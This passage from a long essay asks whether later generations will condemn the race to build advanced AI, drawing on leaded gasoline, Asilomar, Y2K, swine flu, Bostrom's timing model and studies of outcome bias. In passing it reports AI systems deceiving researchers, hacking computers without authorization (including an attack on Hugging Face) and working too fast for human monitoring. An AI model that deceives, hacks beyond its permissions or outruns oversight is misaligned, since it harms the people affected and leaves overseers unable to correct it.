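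The delay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can verify neither the original start date nor the new one. It also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors before the company presented it as a safety measure. The post still accepts that some training run was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The suspicion about timing is reasonable, but a company that cared only about its share price would have had little reason to warn buyers beforehand that safety might slow it down.

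OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, it proposed a moving limit on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence and said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report.

Governments added few binding rules. In late September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). On December 3 the companies agreed with officials on the first deadlines, which were to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal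 standards in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The nuclear powers' testing moratorium of 1958 was also voluntary, and it lasted less than three years.

A defender of the companies could cite several facts that Ethyl's defenders lacked. The companies published alarming findings about their own products, interrupted valuable work, and let in outside evaluators, and some asked for laws that would restrict them. A prosecutor could reply that the companies kept building stronger systems after existing ones broke into other people's computers, that one of the most cautious companies weakened its pledge when rivals drew close, and that the companies alone decided when a pause should end. The prosecutor might also quote the companies' own warnings, which would be unusually good evidence. Both accounts cover the same eleven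 months, and the balance could still shift considerably, since the accord's first deadlines and the end of Anthropic's delay fall around the turn of the year.

### Appiah's three signs

In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, a 2010 essay for the Washington Post, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah used cases such as slavery to identify three signs that later generations may condemn a present practice. People have already heard the arguments against it, its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of answering the moral case, and its supporters avoid learning facts that would force them to face what they are part of. He applied the signs to prisons, factory farming, the isolation of old people and damage to the environment. Anyone can observe the effects of those established practices, whereas the case against the AI race depends partly on a prediction.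 The signs can show that people are evading a question, but not how dangerous a technology is.

AI easily meets the condition that the objections are already familiar. Employees, Nobel laureates and senators raise them, and Anthropic includes some in its prospectus. But critics have objected to nearly every important technology, including many that later generations were glad to have, so familiar objections do little to distinguish AI from other technologies.

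The appeal to necessity fits better. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". On that view, no moral objection could outweigh the need to win. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Frank Howard and Emery Hayhurst defended leaded gasoline in much the same way in the 1920s, when they spoke of civilization and survival among the nations. Amodei also appeals to necessity when he writes about authoritarian states, but he adds the moral reasons that AI might cure sick people and that a careful company might set a good example, though critics can reject these. So the sign fits the American government's case for racing more closely than it fits Anthropic's.

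The companies themselves show the least chosen ignorance. They pay researchers to look for dangerous behavior and publish much of what they find, while Ethyl and GM paid for research that kept the question of harm open. Still, a company can choose ignorance by moving faster than it can learn. Anthropic told investors that its models could work autonomously too fast for human reviewers to monitor, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. If a developer knows it is losing track of what its systems do and speeds up anyway, later generations might see little difference between that and not wanting to know. OpenAI's reported resistance to mandatory audits would also count as chosen ignorance, if Bores is right about it.

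Appiah was thinking at least as much of the people who benefited from a practice at a distance, such as those who wore cotton without thinking about who had picked it. Their counterparts today are customers and shareholders. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning that its delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, though the company was being added to a stock index that day, which required some funds to buy shares. Anyone could have read in the prospectus what the company thought its product might do to humanity.

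## Feared technologies that proved safe, and blame for too much caution

People remember leaded gasoline, cigarettes and atmospheric nuclear testing largely because they turned out badly. A writer who uses them as models for the AI race therefore assumes that it will end badly, which is what the two sides disagree about. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) opened a talk on superintelligence with the Castle Bravo explosion. Optimists likewise choose examples that turned out well. *AI wars*, a column in Hindustan Times, uses Henry Clay, the American politician who decided after the War of 1812 that the United States had to join the race to industrialize. Industrialization made the country rich, so the Clay example favors the optimists as much as Castle Bravo favors the pessimists.

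Experts warned about lead, the companies hurried, and managers gave confident assurances. But one disaster with these features does not show how often technologies that share them end in disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 new technologies end badly, and that experts warned about 9 of those 10 but also about 45 of the 90 that proved harmless. Only 9 of the 54 technologies that experts warned about, or one in six, then ended badly. Estimating the real figure requires finding feared technologies that did no great harm, which is harder because people forget them.

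Choosing cases by their outcome does less damage to the moral lessons. The history of leaded gasoline shows how a company can control research into its own product, which is worth knowing whether or not AI proves dangerous.

### Spliced genes, a collider and test-tube babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to refrain from certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California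 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

No epidemic followed. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the moratorium was a mistake. Researchers also tested whether the fear was justified. At the NIH they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus and found that the bacteria were far less effective at causing infection than the virus itself. The scientists of 1974 gave up a few months' work, and some convenience afterward, to guard against a danger that experiments later showed to be small. If that was a mistake, it did little harm. But Berg's colleagues were mostly academics on public grants, and they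 lost much less by pausing than a company with rivals a few months behind would.

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs it, answered that cosmic rays striking the earth had already repeated the equivalent of the collider's whole program about a million times. Anything a cosmic ray creates might fly straight through the planet, however, while the products of a head-on collision might linger. Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop such black holes, and that these stars still exist. The court dismissed the suit, and the collider has run for years without the disaster the two men feared. Its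 defenders had a very good argument before they switched it on because similar collisions had already happened in nature, but no one has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

In 1971 the American physician and ethicist Leon Kass warned that test-tube babies might be born deformed, and that doctors could not find out without experimenting on them. That year Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing a way to fertilize human eggs in a laboratory. Their first baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, and more than ten million others have been born since. Later studies found somewhat higher rates of premature birth and of some birth defects, partly because the treatment used to produce many twins. The alarm about the children's health was false, but the Catholic Church still objects to the discarding of embryos. Historians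 have tried to explain the council's refusal as a misjudgment, but hardly anyone considers it a serious wrong.

### The year-2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s companies and governments paid programmers to find and correct the dates. A common estimate put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and American intelligence agencies briefly lost the ability to process data from some satellites.

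Programmers say the Y2K bug did little damage because they had fixed it. Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less and had about as few problems. But those countries depended less on computers, and they benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. A clean test would have required leaving a matched set of important systems unrepaired, which nobody was willing to do. The best evidence comes from the repair work, in which programmers found real errors and saw systems fail in trials. That shows the danger existed, but not how large it was, since engineers might have fixed many failures within days. Most likely, the problem was real and people spent too much on parts of it.

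The caution over recombinant DNA is easier to judge than the work on the year-2000 problem because researchers could safely reproduce the feared event in mice. If AI companies slowed down and no catastrophe followed, later judges would have trouble telling whether the caution had been needed, much as they do with the programmers' year-2000 repairs.

### How many alarms are false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators had acted against dangers that did not exist. The first volume, published in 2001, had covered only warnings that people ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

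Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A handful of writers, several of them critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked for a conclusion first from international scientific panels, then from national bodies, and finally in journal articles. Their classification, first published with Martin Krayer von Krauss in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), is as follows.

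| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | A vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Fighting one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed. Needleman and Gee note that the cause was a family of chemicals Midgley invented after his work on leaded gasoline. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out these chemicals, so here too a reader who sees only modest harm can mistake an averted danger for a false alarm.

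Swine flu was one of the four false alarms. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's advisers unanimously favored vaccinating the whole country, and Ford said the government ought "to gamble on the side of caution". The feared epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program in December, after about 40 million of some 200 million Americans had been vaccinated. By then officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among the unvaccinated. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

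The other three cases were less dramatic. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism does not operate in people. American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it feared a blight, which did much less damage than expected. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product that somebody wanted to sell, the kind of mistake opponents of AI regulation have in mind.

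The study gives good reason to distrust claims of "false alarm", since 28 of the 88 alleged false alarms it covers were real dangers. It doesn't show what share of all warnings prove mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about regulation instead of from warnings. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings wrongly ignored, but they did not count ignored warnings in a comparable way. Their definition also leaves out fears that governments never acted on. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is excluded because no authority restricted the vaccine.

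The classification is open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the earlier article labeled highly uncertain risks "real" where nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating the cautious upper limits that regulators assume as measured values. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged certain mountain forests, although most forests showed no effect and the critics had mainly disputed its extent. Some undecided cases have also become clearer since 2013. A review commissioned by WHO found in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Still, the number of false alarms would have to rise from four to several times that before it exceeded the number of real risks on their list.

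A better way to measure the rate is to start from the warnings. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined how 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 turned out, using an earlier researcher's list. According to Resources' review *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The list includes only warnings that became controversial, so the proportion of false ones, about four in ten, may not hold for warnings that drew less attention.

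Mazur also found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group, and that the amount of publicity made no difference. This finding is hard to apply to AI. Hinton and Bengio are eminent scientists, but their probabilities of catastrophe are personal judgments. The laboratory findings of deception and unauthorized hacking are research results, but they concern much smaller dangers. Also, none of the 31 warnings concerned the end of humanity.

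### The forecast that delay will be condemned

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people was "a form of murder". His firm invests in AI companies, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. People do die when a cure is delayed, but "murder" is too strong, since by that standard every government that spends less than it could on medical research is also guilty of murder. Andreessen also ignores the lives that delay might save by preventing a disaster.

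The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, also sees danger in delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, he points out, so doing nothing is not safe either.

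His simplest model considers only people now alive. It assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out to an average of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it now, as against never, lengthens the average life if

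(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life instead, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. It also compares launching now with never launching, while most people who want to slow down want to launch later and more safely. Bostrom models that choice too. He supposes that safety research steadily reduces the risk, and looks for the moment when a further year of waiting would cost more life through ordinary deaths than it gained through safety. The best delay is

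t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, a starting risk of 10 percent justifies a delay of only about five weeks, and a risk of 25 percent a delay of a little over four years. In more elaborate versions Bostrom finds that pausing does most good after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, because they can then study the real thing. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

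One objection to the model is that it gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that counting them can justify even very long delays that reduce the risk of extinction. Another objection is that the model treats 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40, though he concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. In a version that allows for this reluctance, the recommended waits are somewhat longer.

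The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for herself, while a handful of companies would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people, which is a fair point against anyone who thinks delay does no harm. But it also means that people disagree about the timing, and averaging their interests cannot replace their consent.

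In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. One commenter on the online version of the paper expected people to quote it loosely as a case for speed anyway.

Much of Bostrom's policy discussion is about how pauses can go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse one later when they need it. He thinks a pause is least risky when the leading company uses its own lead to work on safety, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. This resembles Anthropic's 2026 policy of pausing only when it is well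 ahead. Bostrom notes that this is difficult now because the leaders are only a few months apart.

### The dead whom nobody counts

Even if delay kills people, later generations may not notice. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe deformities in thousands of babies elsewhere. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. No official is as well known for holding up a good drug. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that slow American approval of beta blockers, heart drugs already used in Britain, was causing thousands of deaths a year, but few people could name anyone responsible. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened to her, but a widow whose husband died of a heart attack had no way of knowing that a drug sold in London might have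 saved him. Likewise, people who catch food poisoning from meat have no way of knowing whether irradiating it would have prevented their illness.

Some people do condemn delay. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop opposing Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace answered that nobody had shown the rice worked. The charge has not become widely accepted, and Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms among their undecided cases.

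Critics also blame the American retreat from nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for the country's dependence on coal and gas, which kill people through air pollution. But utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, mainly because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was weak. Holding cautious people responsible for deaths requires showing that their caution caused the delay.

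The harm from a delay in AI might be easier to count. If an AI system eventually finds a cure for a common cancer, historians will know when it was found and when any earlier pause took place. At today's rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year pause. Only some of them could have been saved, because new medicines need trials and have to reach patients, but people who lost a parent in those years might well be angry. They would still have to decide whether the pause had been unnecessary, which would be hard because a world where researchers had used it to correct a dangerous fault would look much like one where there had been no fault. As with the year-2000 problem, this uncertainty protects people who delay from blame but also deprives them of credit.

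### If AI proves ordinary

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is better compared with electricity or the internet, whereas both Andreessen and the people who fear extinction expect it to be unlike anything before it. AI methods may improve quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses, hospitals and governments to take decades to rebuild their work around them, and people to keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They still worry about inequality, worse working conditions and damage to the press, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power.

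The computer scientist Cal Newport is harsher about the companies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that merely enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. A reader replied beneath the essay that the best models had scored below 2 percent early in the year on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, and had solved it by September. Progress that fast makes it hard to be sure what a few more years will bring, though a model that solves one test is still far from outthinking everyone.

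If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, later generations would probably condemn particular acts rather than the race as a whole. In the 1860s two American companies raced to build a railroad across the continent, with government loans and land grants that grew with every mile. Their grading crews met in Utah, passed each other and kept preparing parallel routes for some 200 miles. People today generally admire the railroad and remember that waste as comic, but they condemn the taking of Native American land and the treatment of the Chinese workers who laid much of the track. The equivalents for AI might be discrimination, deepfakes, hacking and what happened to the workers it displaced.

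Later generations would judge the developers more harshly if Newport is right. He calls the OpenAI experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face reckless, and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a highway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He believes the companies tolerate such damage because they think humanity's fate depends on their winning. If superintelligence was never within reach, the harm brought no benefit, whereas leaded gasoline at least worked, and the developers could not defend themselves by saying that China would otherwise have got there first. Newport wants the government to step in but does not want AI research to stop, because he thinks these harms come from reckless experiments and are entirely avoidable.

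If AI proved safe, people who had warned of extinction would also bear some blame. When a warning proves false, money is wasted, people are frightened for nothing, and regulators lose the credibility they need for the next danger, according to the publisher's summary of Mazur's book. The treatment of Ford's officials is probably a fair guide to how harshly later generations would judge those who gave the warnings. The press accused the officials of incompetence when swine flu failed to appear, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits over the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. Few Americans now remember the episode.

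## How the verdict depends on what happens

If swine flu had spread in 1976, people might now remember President Ford's advisers as heroes for recommending mass vaccination, even though they would have made the same recommendation on the same evidence. A prediction that later generations will condemn the AI race is likewise partly a prediction about how the race will end.

One way to handle this is to take each possible ending separately, estimate how likely it is and how likely people would then be to condemn the race, and add up the results:

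P(C) = Σ P(o) × P(C | o)

P(C) is the probability of condemnation, P(o) is the probability of a particular outcome o, and P(C | o) is the probability of condemnation if o occurs. The symbol Σ means adding the products P(o) × P(C | o) for every outcome. The outcomes must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen. The forecast also needs a date, since a race that few people have condemned by 2050 might still be notorious by 2100.

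Nobody knows the right numbers, but the formula helps people find out what they disagree about. Two people might both put the chance of condemnation at 20 percent, one because she thinks a disaster is unlikely and the other because he thinks a disaster is likely but would leave few people to pass judgment.

### Extinction and the forecast

If AI kills everyone, no human will be left to condemn anyone, so condemnation will be possible only if the surviving machines make moral judgments. Bratrud warned that history might not exist to damn today's leaders, and asked what we will say "if we are left to say anything".

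Two hypothetical races illustrate the odd effect this has on the forecast. Each has a 20 percent chance of disaster and an 80 percent chance of a good outcome, but the disasters differ.

| Outcome | Chance of condemnation if it happens | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Survivable catastrophe | 90% | 19% | 1% |
| Good outcome | 10% | 80% | 80% |

The formula gives:

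Race A: (0.01 × 0) + (0.19 × 0.9) + (0.80 × 0.1) = 0.251

Race B: (0.19 × 0) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.80 × 0.1) = 0.089

Forecasts about later generations usually assume that there will be some. Dividing each probability of condemnation by the chance that somebody survives, which is 0.99 for Race A and 0.81 for Race B, gives the probability that later generations will condemn the race if they exist. This is about 0.25 for Race A and about 0.11 for Race B. Race B is nineteen times as likely to kill everyone, but its developers face less than half the risk of a bad reputation.

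The same thing happens with other numbers. Let d be the total chance of disaster, e the part of it that is extinction, s the chance of condemnation after a survivable catastrophe and g the chance after a good outcome. Then

P(C | judges exist) = [s(d − e) + g(1 − d)] / (1 − e)

If people are more likely to condemn a race after a catastrophe they survive than after a success, the forecast probability that later generations, if there are any, will condemn it falls as a larger share of the possible disasters would cause extinction. This holds for any fixed chance of disaster between 0 and 100 percent. If every disaster would cause extinction, the forecast equals the probability of condemnation after a success. When that probability is 10 percent, a race with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone and a 1 percent chance of ending well has the same 10 percent forecast as a race with no chance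 of disaster. A low probability of condemnation is therefore no evidence that a gamble is safe.

The example assumes that lucky survivors of Race B would condemn it no more often than lucky survivors of Race A would condemn theirs, but they might do so more often. If survivors of Race B learned how near they had come to extinction and condemned the race about 25 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the two forecasts would be roughly equal. The result depends on whether people judge a gamble by its odds or by how it turned out.

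### Good decisions, bad results

Psychologists have tested how outcomes affect people's judgments of small gambles. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Each student read two versions of the case, far apart in the questionnaire, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

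The researchers told the students to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision. The students already had the odds, so the result should have given them no new information. But they rated the physician's thinking 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap between success and failure was 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no, but all seven had done so, including some who denied it.

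In another of the experiments, 40 people rated bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one bet, a man could take a guaranteed $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. People thus rate caution lower when they learn that taking the risk would have turned out well. They rarely learn this in real life, but they could if one country stopped developing AI and another continued without harm.

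*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. Each person read one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. On the same scale, the average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, both large by the usual standards of psychology. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 study.

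These results support the assumption that s is greater than g, but they give little indication of how much greater. People who heard that the patient died approved of the decision less, but on average they still thought it more right than wrong. The experiment also lacked a group that heard no result, so it can't show whether success raises a rating or failure lowers it. The case is mild compared with the AI race, since the risk and the benefit were both the man's own.

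Calling it "bias" to judge a decision by its outcome implies that outcomes should not count, and most people in the replication disagreed. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 participants leaned toward no, and they too gave higher ratings after success. If later generations blame the developers of AI for a catastrophe partly because it happened, many of them will think they are right to do so.

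### Comparing both outcomes

People seem to rely less on results when they see both the successful and unsuccessful versions of a decision. In the 1988 experiment, where each student rated every case, students gave both versions the same rating in 46 percent of the pairs. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Results affected ratings much more in the replication, where nobody saw both versions, which fits this explanation. However, Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two designs. The replication also used only one of the original scenarios, which may have produced an especially large effect.

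In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery report that the vast majority of participants who compared a lucky and an unlucky person judged them equally blameworthy. When different participants judged each person separately, they blamed the unlucky one more. Even in the direct comparison, the outcome affected the punishment people recommended more than the blame they assigned.

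Comparing cases side by side does not always help people discount luck. In experiments that Ovul Sezer and colleagues published in 2016, participants judged someone with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, someone with unfair intentions whose action turned out well, or both. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results than those who judged only one. Drawing attention to the intentions beforehand reduced the effect. The most likely explanation is that a side-by-side comparison helps when luck is the only difference, because everyone can then see that it is luck. When the cases also differ in other ways, the results may be the easiest thing to compare.

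Later generations will live in only one of the possible worlds, like study participants who saw a single version. A historian can ask readers to imagine the other ending, but few people read history that way.

### What people think they would have known

Hindsight makes the judges harsher still. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four endings had been. Students who didn't know the ending put the probability of a British victory at about 34 percent, while those he had told that the British won put it at about 57 percent. Other groups likewise gave a higher probability to whichever ending he had told them, true or not. In later experiments he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or to estimate what uninformed people had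 said, and their figures were still too high. Gilad Feldman's group in Hong Kong, which also ran the outcome-bias replication, repeated some of the early hindsight experiments in 2021 and found the same effect.

Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases to exclude hindsight, but they point out that outside a laboratory it could combine with the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. After a catastrophe, Hinton's warnings would look obvious and the developers would seem to have ignored what everybody knew. If nothing happened, readers would wonder why anyone had taken the warnings seriously. Still, the developers' published estimates would limit how far hindsight could distort the record. A historian could quote Amodei to show that he thought the risk substantial, whereas Fischhoff's students had nothing to check their impressions against.

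It would be partly reasonable to blame a government more harshly after a disaster. When judges don't know what the government knew, a bad result is evidence about it. Suppose, for illustration, that people start out thinking a race was equally likely to carry a 2 percent or a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurs, they should raise the probability that the race carried the higher risk to about 96 percent. If none occurs, they should lower it to about 34 percent.

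Baron and Hershey note that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Much of the case against the cigarette companies came from documents disclosed in lawsuits, which were possible only because smokers had fallen ill or governments had paid for their care. If the AI race ends well, nobody may ever have the standing or the interest to demand the companies' internal messages, and the developers could escape condemnation even if those messages were damning.

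### A catastrophe with survivors

The 90 percent in the example may be too high, because people can be furious about a disaster without blaming the race. Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, observes that the first major AI disaster will not affect all countries, companies and people equally. The worst-hit country might blame its rival for building the system, the rival might blame saboteurs, and unaffected companies might blame the one whose model was involved. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a weapon, many people would blame only the terrorist.

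Something like this happened after the First World War. The victors wrote Germany's responsibility for the war into the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Edward Grey, who had been Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, wrote in 1925 that the growth of armaments had made it inevitable. People still argue about which explanation is nearer the truth. People on every side could blame the arms race, but it was more satisfying to blame the enemy.

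If the chance of condemnation after a survivable catastrophe were 50 percent instead of 90, the figure for Race A would fall from 0.25 to about 0.18, and the figure for Race B would hardly change.

Outrage does not always produce quick agreement on a remedy. Garton Ash points out that a treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons came into force only a quarter of a century after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks AI will be harder to control because competing corporations are building it, as if there had been ten separate Manhattan Projects.

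### Slow harm

Harm can also accumulate without any single disaster. AI might worsen discrimination, weaken the press or make people less able to think for themselves, a little each year. Leaded gasoline did its damage in roughly this way, and condemnation of the people responsible took most of a century. Someone who forecast in 1960 that Kettering would one day have a bad name would have looked foolish but been right. When harm builds up this way, the verdict depends more on when it is made than on the size of the harm.

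Condemnation would be hard to reach for other reasons too. If nearly everybody used AI, researchers would have few unexposed people to compare users with, as happened with lead. The harm might also make people less able to recognize it. Lead lowered the intelligence of the population that eventually had to work out its effects, and a society that relied on AI for its reasoning might struggle to notice that its reasoning had declined.

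Even well-documented slow harm would not necessarily count against the race. If developers without rivals would have released the same discriminatory hiring software a year later, the fault lies with the product and its sellers. Critics would need to show that competition made the harm worse, for example by leading a company to cut testing short to match a competitor's launch.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but quite differently after a failure, even though chance had separated the near miss from the failure.

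In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley told only some participants about earlier near misses. Those who were told chose a riskier option. The researchers concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. This counts against another possible explanation, that they had sensibly learned from the near misses, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than one feared.

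Foam broke off and struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the same kind of debris caused the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. All seven astronauts aboard died. Peter Madsen, a management scholar at Brigham Young University, found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. NASA was reporting few near misses at the time of *Columbia*'s last flight.

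How people think of a near miss affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied responses to threats such as hurricanes and storms approaching an oil rig. People who thought of an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The Cuban missile crisis is usually remembered as a disaster that almost happened, and the partial test ban followed within a year.

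People can describe the hacking of Hugging Face as a harmless failure of a test or, like Amodei, as a warning of something much worse. If AI development produces many such incidents and no disaster, later generations will probably treat most of them as successes, much as the participants treated the lucky project manager.

Tinsley has since written that near misses precede many, perhaps most, man-made disasters. But people do not investigate the near misses that led to nothing, and the public may not even hear of them, so this does not show that most near misses lead to disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The story became widely known only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and by then people told it more as an example of one man's good sense than as a criticism of the governments that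 had depended on it.

### Success by skill or by luck

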